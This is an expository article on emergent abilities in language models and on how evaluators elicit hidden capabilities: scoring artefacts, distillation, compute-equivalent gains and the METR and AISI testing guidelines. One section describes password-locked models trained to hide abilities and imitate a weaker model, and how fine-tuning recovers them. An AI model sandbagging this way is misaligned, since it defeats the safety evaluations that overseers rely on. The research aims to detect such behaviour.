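PaLM 540B corrected a substantial share of each kind of error that PaLM 62B made. One problem asks how many 6-inch pieces someone can cut from 4 feet of wire. PaLM 62B multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. PaLM 540B converted the length to 48 inches, divided by 6 and got 8.

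This analysis is suggestive, but it covers only problems that PaLM 62B missed, so it leaves out any new mistakes by PaLM 540B. Some corrections were also inevitable, because the two models' GSM8K scores imply that PaLM 540B solved at least 38% of the problems that PaLM 62B missed. The more informative result is that PaLM 540B corrected more than one kind of error, which wouldn't have happened if size had only improved its arithmetic.

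### The claim that abilities emerge

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, treat such results as examples of a general phenomenon. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On a graph of accuracy against scale, the line stays near chance and then climbs steeply. They also count a prompting method as emergent if it has no effect, or makes performance worse, until the model is large enough.

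One example in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" is MMLU, a benchmark on which models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing on average, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. If abilities really appear this suddenly, a developer could train a larger model and find that it has a dangerous ability that smaller models showed no sign of.

The reported thresholds vary widely. LaMDA needed 68 billion parameters to benefit from chain-of-thought prompting on word problems. But when researchers fine-tuned LaMDA models to use a scratchpad for eight-digit addition, 40 million parameters were enough. Addition is a simpler task, but the difference suggests that writing out steps doesn't alone require a large model. Learning the procedure from a few demonstrations may be the harder part.

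### The objection that scoring creates the jumps

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that most of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose an answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Then:

probability that the whole answer is right = pᴸ

average number of wrong tokens = L(1 − p)

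For an answer of 20 tokens, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens per answer | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |

Suppose the three rows are three models, each ten times as large as the one before. The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, halving at each step. But someone who sees only the last column will think that the smallest model can't do the task at all and that the ability then appears suddenly. A small test makes this mistake more likely, because a model with a true accuracy of 1% has about a 60% chance of getting every question wrong on a 50-question test.

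Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea by having four GPT models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Accuracy on the longer answers seemed to jump with model size. When the researchers instead measured token edit distance, the number of tokens they would have to change to correct each answer, the same outputs improved steadily with size. With more test problems, even the smallest model scored above chance. The researchers also found that more than 92% of the abilities others had labeled emergent in BIG-Bench, the large collection of tasks from which BIG-Bench Hard comes, appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and picking the right option. Neither rule gives partial credit.

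Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is only an approximation, because a model's errors on different tokens are not independent. Their arithmetic experiment has the same gap between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, so it can't show how smoothly performance improved in between.

### Replies to the objection

Partial credit can measure the wrong thing, so a smooth curve may not help predict the score people care about. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487, which is 9724. An answer of 2724 may be only one token away from the right one, but it is off by 7,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar problem with unscrambling words. Token edit distance improved at first and then leveled off, and it correlated poorly with the share of words the models got right.

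In another reply, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. The loss is the average of −log p over the tokens of the training text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better prediction.

"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" tested models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 12 benchmarks at several points during training, which ran to as many as 3 trillion tokens. Models of different sizes with the same loss had about the same scores. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On MMLU, GSM8K and two Chinese tests, they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed. A loss of 2.2 means the model typically gives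 the correct next token a probability of about exp(−2.2) ≈ 0.11. The exact threshold depends on the training text and the tokenizer, so it doesn't carry over to other models.

If the loss is what matters, a small model can pass the threshold by training for longer. On MMLU, the threshold remained when Du and colleagues measured the probability of the right option instead of accuracy, which is good evidence that scoring doesn't create every jump. But they tried such measures only on MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, so scoring could still explain the jump on GSM8K, where a correct answer requires a whole chain of correct steps.

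Chance in training could reconcile the two sides. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) replaced the last attention layer and the output layer of two small Qwen2.5 models with random weights. They retrained each model 80 times from different random starting points, on a mixture of MMLU questions and news. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, the 0.5-billion-parameter copies split into two groups. One scored near 0% because it never learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, and the other scored 25% or more. The 1.5-billion-parameter copies consistently scored around 25% or higher.

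The probability that training succeeds can therefore rise gradually with size, while each model either has the ability or lacks it. Most published graphs include only one model per size, so they show a jump wherever the next larger model happens to have the ability. Models with and without the ability still formed two distinct groups when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for what changes inside a model when a capability emerges. They used five sizes of Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs of each. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the prompt. Some of the smallest models never learned this, while every run at 160 million and 410 million parameters did. Larger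 models also learned it earlier on average.

In each successful run, the probability of the right answer rose abruptly between one saved copy of the model and the next. When the researchers imposed the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later copy on the earlier one, they recovered most of the difference. Two of the heads worked together to copy earlier text, like the induction heads that Olsson and colleagues had described. The models are tiny and the tasks simple, but the experiment identifies a cause of the jump that is unrelated to scoring.

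Sun and Wang (2025), as described by Berti and colleagues, analyzed two sets of models from a public leaderboard, one with 1,186 models and the other with 4,569. They found no sharp transition with model size on any of the 12 benchmarks. This is compatible with the experiments on single training runs, because combining thousands of differently trained models would blur jumps that happen at different sizes.

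Emergent abilities may also depend largely on prompting. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes the argument that they result from instruction tuning combined with a predictable improvement in learning from examples in the prompt. The main evidence comes from Lu and colleagues (2023), who tested four model families on 22 tasks. According to Berti and colleagues, the models without demonstrations did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks. Newer models do well on many hard tasks without demonstrations, so the result may not hold for them. But it raises the possibility that some small models had an ability and couldn't use the prompt meant to elicit it.

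All-or-nothing scoring probably explains many of the reported jumps, especially on tasks with long answers. Some abilities do seem to appear abruptly during training. The evidence doesn't support the idea that each ability appears at a fixed number of parameters.

### How the threshold moved

The published thresholds began to fall almost immediately. In the emergence paper, Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which GPT-3 and LaMDA 137B scored close to chance but PaLM 62B did better, despite being smaller and trained with less computation. Instruction tuning had already worked on the 11-billion-parameter T0 and the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT.

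Flan-T5 showed that instruction tuning could work in even smaller models. In *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*, Chung, Hou and colleagues (2022) gave Google's T5 models much the same training as Flan-PaLM. The 3-billion-parameter version scored 52.4% on MMLU, compared with 43.9% for GPT-3. This counts against the idea that 40 tasks had used up the capacity of FLAN's 8-billion-parameter model, since Flan-T5 was smaller and trained on many more tasks. The comparison isn't exact, because T5 has a different architecture and kind of pretraining.

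For chain of thought, the main advance was distillation, or training a small model on text written by a larger one. *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason* (Magister, Mallinson and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter T5 on chains of thought from PaLM 540B, which raised its GSM8K score from 8.1% to 22.0%. By 2025, much smaller models could learn much more this way. DeepSeek trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on R1's reasoning, and it scored 83.9% on 500 problems from MATH and 28.9% on the 2024 AIME. GPT-4o, which wasn't a reasoning model, scored 74.6% and 9.3%.

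Chain-of-thought prompting lowered GPT 6.7B's score on GSM8K in 2022, but it brought the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to 91.1% in the 2026 comparison. Even SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, did far better than PaLM 540B, though it had the advantage of training on GSM8K problems.

Model size is now a poor predictor of performance, even among models of similar age. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests models on operations with strings of characters, such as checking for palindromes. With four demonstrations and reasoning turned on, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had the highest average score, 0.818 out of 1. On one task, calculating the edit distance between strings, it scored 50 to 59 points higher than models with 27, 31 and 32 billion parameters.

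### What took the place of parameters

Better training data and longer training explain much of why some smaller models outperform larger ones. LLaMA-13B could outperform GPT-3 on MMLU with less than a tenth of the parameters, which Du and colleagues attribute to more training tokens and better filtering of the text. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM 62B's performance may be partly due to more code and multilingual text in its training data, and to a tokenizer that splits numbers into single digits. They couldn't test each difference separately because retraining the model many times would cost too much.

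Post-training then gave small models what they had lacked in 2022. A model trained on thousands of worked solutions doesn't need eight demonstrations to learn how to lay out its reasoning, and it usually ends with an answer that a program can read.

Smaller models also made up for some of their missing parameters by doing more computation when answering. Generating a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, so a 7-billion-parameter model that writes 1,000 tokens does about as much arithmetic as a 175-billion-parameter model that writes 40. The smaller model also carries out far more steps in sequence.

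In *QuantumBench*, Minami, Ishigaki and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of adding computation, larger models and more reasoning tokens, on 769 multiple-choice questions about quantum science. Among models that weren't trained to reason, accuracy clearly rose with size, but none got above 80%. Reasoning models matched the large non-reasoning models with fewer parameters. Their accuracy rose with the reasoning-effort setting and dropped markedly at the lowest setting. The reasoning models were also trained differently, so the extra tokens may not explain their whole advantage.

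This substitution works less well for facts. A model can work out 5 × 14 by writing more steps, but reasoning won't recover a date that isn't stored in its weights and can't be derived from what is. Wei and colleagues note that answering factual questions without looking anything up may require enough parameters to hold the facts. Small reasoning models should therefore come closest to large ones in mathematics and logic.

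### Drawing conclusions from one size of model

If Google had tried instruction tuning only on models with up to 8 billion parameters, it would have concluded that the method makes models worse. This mistake is easy to make because experiments on small models are cheap. A negative result on a small model should count only as a result about that model until someone tries the method on a larger or better-trained one.

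A larger model may succeed at a task that the largest available model fails. GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Brown and colleagues suspected that the cause was its architecture, which processes text only from left to right, and suggested training a model of similar size that processes text in both directions. Wei and colleagues point out that PaLM 540B later beat chance with the same left-to-right design, while PaLM 62B had not.

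Positive results can also fail to carry over to newer models. Worked demonstrations greatly improved PaLM's performance on math problems, but they add little for strong recent models that already write out their steps. Other effects of prompts also change with model size, such as the extent to which a model follows demonstrations with flipped labels.

A low score from a weak model is especially hard to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or may be unable to use the method. Suppose a small model scores 3% on GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompting, and 60% of its responses contain no readable answer. Of the readable answers, 7.5% are right, which is better but still poor. The tester can also use a program to redo the arithmetic, as was done with UL2, or check whether the model gives the right answer a higher probability than a wrong one. If the model does badly on all of these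 measures, it is more likely to lack the ability.

The value of a method is the difference between a model's scores with and without it, and a new generation of models can change either score. Most of the change since 2022 has been in scores with chain of thought. The Qwen model gained 68 points from chain of thought on GSM8K, compared with 39 for PaLM 540B, although their scores without it were fairly close. Nobody could have calculated that gain from the 2022 results. Even the claim that larger models gain more from chain of thought can depend on the choice of baseline. Testers therefore need to remeasure both scores for each new generation, preferably on several sizes of model.

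## What prompted scores can show in capability evaluations

Remeasuring each new model with the best known prompts still gives only a lower bound on what it can do, since one fair prompt that works reliably proves an ability but failed prompts don't disprove it. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release needs an upper bound. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes one way to get one. In tests before the release, the developer replaces untrusted users with testers who are at least as dangerous, and assumes that the users will do no better. This assumption can fail if elicitation methods improve after the release, especially when anyone can download the model.

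### Why failed prompts prove so little

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that standard prompts hid what large models could do on 7.7% of benchmark problems. Larger models did worse than smaller ones on these problems, but did better when the prompt asked for brief answers.

No known general method can quickly rule out a better prompt. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that deciding whether a text prompt of reasonable length would make a given transformer solve a given task is NP-complete, even if the task has only one question. A proposed prompt is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists think no such method exists. The theorem is about the worst case, so the search may be much easier for real models and ordinary tasks.

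Some failures reflect a real limit. There are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, but about 10⁶⁰ possible answer keys for a test of 200 yes-or-no questions. If the model always picks the most probable token, each prompt produces one set of answers, so ten-token prompts can't produce most of those keys. Yu and colleagues prove more generally that text prompts of reasonable length can't make a fixed transformer solve every task.

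Yu and colleagues show that the number of questions a tester uses to choose a prompt must grow roughly in proportion to the prompt's length for success on those questions to carry over to others. A 1,000-token prompt tuned on 20 questions may work only on those 20.

### Measuring the gap on one model

To measure an elicitation gap, testers improve the elicitation of the same underlying model and record how much its score rises. METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, did this with GPT-4 on 195 tasks, such as building a simple web service or repairing a faulty server. Using the same simple agent program, the base model solved 5% of the tasks with a demonstration in its prompt, and the June 2023 version, which OpenAI had post-trained, solved 30%.

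METR then improved the prompts and tools, and trained a reward model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight candidate actions at each step. These changes raised the success rate to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. So training the model to follow instructions and act as an agent made much more difference than METR's later additions.

The experiment may exaggerate that contrast. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, and it chose tasks partly because recent agents could sometimes do them. It also expects better methods to raise the 38% further, since it couldn't fine-tune GPT-4 freely. Two popular open-source agent programs did noticeably worse than METR's simple one with the same model, so a poor setup can easily lower a score.

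### Converting a gain into training computation

A rise of 8 points on METR's tasks is hard to compare with a rise of 8 points on MMLU. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, propose a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training computation to get the same improvement without the method:

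1. Measure the score p of a model trained with computation C, without the method.
2. Measure its score p* with the method.
3. Estimate C′, the training computation that a similar model would need to score p* without the method.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Suppose a prompt raises a model's score from 40% to 52%, and that scores in this model family rise by b points for every tenfold increase in training computation. Then:

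C′ / C = 10^((p* − p) / b)

If b is 10, the gain is 10^1.2, or about 16, so the prompt raises the score as much as using 16 times the training computation would. If b is 20, the same 12-point improvement gives a gain of only about 4. On a benchmark where more training barely helps, b is close to zero and the gain becomes enormous, although the prompt is no more useful.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so they could usually get only a lower bound from published results. On GSM8K, for example, PaLM 62B with a chain of thought beat PaLM 540B without one. Both models were trained on the same number of tokens, so the larger one took about 9 times as much computation to train (540/62).

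| Method | Task | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | CoQA | about 2 |
| Few-shot prompting | SuperGLUE | over 26 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | GSM8K | about 9 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | joining last letters | over 67 |
| InstructGPT's training | human preference | over 3,900 |
| InstructGPT's training | many standard benchmarks | little or none |
| Tools such as a calculator and search engine | facts, mathematics and dates | over 20 |
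| A translation tool | translation | little or none |
| An agent that searches over possible solutions | short Python programs | over 10 |

The figure of 3,900 is too high as a measure of ability, because InstructGPT's training aimed directly at human preference. The chain-of-thought figures are probably too high as well, because PaLM 540B trained on too little text for its size and so gained less from its extra computation than a well-trained model would have.

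Davidson and colleagues therefore made a second estimate from Anthropic models with 52 and 175 billion parameters. They estimated a factor of only 1.2 to 2 for chain of thought on seven benchmarks, mostly of knowledge, science and language understanding. Without chain of thought, the larger model did worse than the smaller one on the eighth benchmark, AQuA, so the calculation gave no meaningful result there, even though chain of thought raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points.

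A later estimate, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), puts the gain for models trained to reason at around 10 on two mathematics tests and one graduate-level science test, with a plausible range of 1 to 100. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the training and the longer reasoning contributed about equally, assuming the model was essentially Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. About 10% of the benchmarks Epoch examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning.

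Fine-tuning typically took under 1% of the computation used to train the original model. Prompting required no further training, though a chain of thought could increase the computation for each answer up to tenfold. Many people who could not afford to train a large model can therefore improve one, which is why Davidson and colleagues want evaluators to treat measured capabilities as lower bounds.

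### Abilities hidden on purpose

Researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know to test how well an elicitation method works. Few such models occur naturally, so Greenblatt and colleagues made some by fine-tuning models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. One 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs like those of a 1-billion-parameter model unless the prompt contained the password.

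A tester who knows only ordinary prompts would conclude that a model trained to answer badly without a password is weak. On MMLU, the model answered badly even though the prompt included a correctly solved question. Adding the password restored its performance, which shows that it still had the ability.

Fine-tuning recovered most of the hidden performance without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and competition mathematics, training on a single good solution was often enough. MMLU required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information. Training on one subject also tended to unlock others, even when they had different passwords.

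The quality of the examples mattered more than the number. Locked models trained on solutions from the weaker Llama 7B outperformed it, but often stayed far below what they could do with the password, no matter how many solutions they trained on. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues argue that their result weakens the conclusions from that test. A tester may have no better examples if the hidden ability exceeds what people or other models can demonstrate.

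Reinforcement learning needs a way to recognize good answers but no demonstrations. It recovered most of the performance on programming and on explaining errors in code. It did worse on MATH, where the locked model imitated a model so bad at mathematics that there was rarely a correct solution to reward.

A password is a very simple lock, and an ability hidden for some other reason might be harder to recover. In a test with tiny models, unlocking took two to four times as much data when the lock was present from the start of training as when it was added through fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues also did not specifically try to make the locks resist clever prompts, so their experiments provide little evidence about how prompting compares with fine-tuning on a well-hidden ability.

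### How little training is enough

One way to limit how much fine-tuning can teach a model is to change very few weights. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) trained small, randomly chosen sets of parameters and measured how much of the benefit of full fine-tuning they recovered:

share recovered = (score with k parameters − original score) / (score with full fine-tuning − original score)

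Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap between the pretrained model's score and its score after full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. For example, if a pretrained model scores 30% and full fine-tuning brings it to 80%, recovering half the gap means a score of 55%.

If each parameter takes 16 bits, 100 of them hold 200 bytes. As with the 545-byte program for Olmo 3, that is too little to hold a new skill, so the training must mostly have elicited what the model had already learned. But the answer format can account for part of such a gap, so recovering half of the gap doesn't necessarily mean recovering half of the underlying ability.

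Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much information the model absorbs during fine-tuning. Before the model trains on each example, they record its loss ℓᵢ, the number of bits needed to encode the right answer using the model's predictions. A model that gives the answer a probability of 1/16 has a loss of 4 bits, and one that gives it 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit. After training on n examples, they subtract what the finished model would need for n new ones:

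excess description length = Σᵢ ℓᵢ − n × (average loss of the finished model on new examples)

Suppose two models train on 100 examples, and each starts with a loss of 4 bits per answer and ends with a loss of 1. The first drops to 1 bit after five examples, so its total is 5 × 4 + 95 × 1 = 115 bits and its excess is 115 − 100 = 15 bits. The second improves steadily, averaging 2.5 bits per answer, so its excess is 250 − 100 = 150 bits. Both improved by the same amount, but the first absorbed a tenth as much information. This suggests that fine-tuning mostly elicited an existing ability in the first model and taught the second a new one.

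The comparison needs care because a single example can sometimes remove a lot of uncertainty about a rule the model didn't know. Learning the answer format can also cause an early drop in loss unrelated to the ability. The result also depends on the training procedure, so a tester should use the same one for both models. Donoway and colleagues support the proposal with proofs and simplified examples, but tests on models with known abilities would be needed to show how well it separates the two cases in practice.

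### When a low score can count as absence

A low score is good evidence that an ability is absent only if the same tests would probably have found the ability had it been there. Let h be the probability, before testing, that the model has the ability, and d the probability that the tests would reveal it if so. If the tests find nothing, the probability that the model has the ability anyway is:

h(1 − d) / (h(1 − d) + 1 − h)

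If a model has a 50% chance of having an ability before testing, and the tests detect such abilities half the time, a failure still leaves a 33% chance that the model has the ability. That chance falls to 2% if the tests detect such abilities 98% of the time. Testers can estimate the detection rate by running the whole procedure on models known to have the ability. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) recommends checking the procedure on a familiar model such as GPT-4 and suggests trying it on a password-locked model.

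The guidelines also ask testers to read every failed run and find out what went wrong. They divide failures into three groups:

- **Spurious failures** have little to do with ability and are easy to fix. The model might refuse, wait for a user who isn't there, or receive instructions that a bug has cut short. Testers should fix these even during the final test, or count the run as a success.
- **Real failures** have no obvious fix, such as wrong reasoning about a difficult technical concept. Testers should try to correct them on a separate set of practice tasks, but leave any that remain in the final test.
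- **Tradeoffs** are failures where the fix could cause problems elsewhere. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to check less could cause mistakes on other tasks. Testers can treat these either way.

At the end, testers should declare that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to do so. Failures on easy tasks suggest that the elicitation is poor. METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way when it published the guidelines, and called them "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

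AISI has a similar checklist for its own experiments. It requires researchers to set a suitable baseline, run a pilot study, fix glaring failures and try every prompting technique that might help, including chain of thought. They also have to report attempts that didn't work, which lets anyone judging a low score see how hard the testers tried.

AISI also matches the elicitation to the person who might misuse the model. A novice may not know how to write a good prompt or tell whether an answer is right, while a well-funded group can run several copies of the model together. A developer may therefore have good evidence that a novice couldn't get dangerous help from a model, but much weaker evidence about an expert with access to its weights. The evidence that a model lacks a capability is strongest when both prompting and fine-tuning on good demonstrations have failed and the remaining errors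 are real.

Developers can allow for methods that nobody has invented yet by acting before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous. Davidson and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and a threshold as reached once the model passed half the tasks.

### Tools and agent scaffolds beside the three methods

For the strongest current models, a tester usually gains more by providing the right tools than by adding demonstrations or the words "think step by step". These models have already learned to follow instructions and reason during training, and demonstrations now help mainly with private rules or unusual formats.

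*CME-SpectrumBench* (Wong, Tennyson and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 190 questions about simulated measurements of materials. Each question contained solved examples, usually three, and a large table of numbers. A perfect answer scored 1, and an answer off by a typical experimental error scored 0.5. The best model averaged 0.34 with the examples alone. The best score with a Python interpreter was 0.46, about the same as the 0.45 from code that a graduate student wrote over three days.

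The interpreter raised scores substantially when the data had little noise, but hardly at all when the data was very noisy. Some models, including Claude Opus 4.5, gained much more than others. Models given the interpreter also received the data as files instead of text in the prompt, which may account for some of the gain. Wong and colleagues had included solved examples partly to make the scores depend less on the tester's skill at elicitation. A tester who used those examples without the interpreter would still have underestimated how well some of these models could analyze the data.

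Once a model has suitable tools, a more elaborate agent scaffold may add little. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared the time horizons models reached with METR's general-purpose scaffolds and with products that Anthropic and OpenAI had optimized for their own models. A model's time horizon is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. METR repeatedly resampled the results and counted how often each product came out ahead. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's simple loop of actions and results in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's scaffold in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

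The products sometimes failed because they were designed for use with a person. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more, although no user was there to accept. METR also had to rescore some correct answers that its program had rejected because of extra spaces or line breaks. METR thinks small changes, such as telling the models not to give up early, could moderately improve the products' results. But quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its preliminary time horizon.
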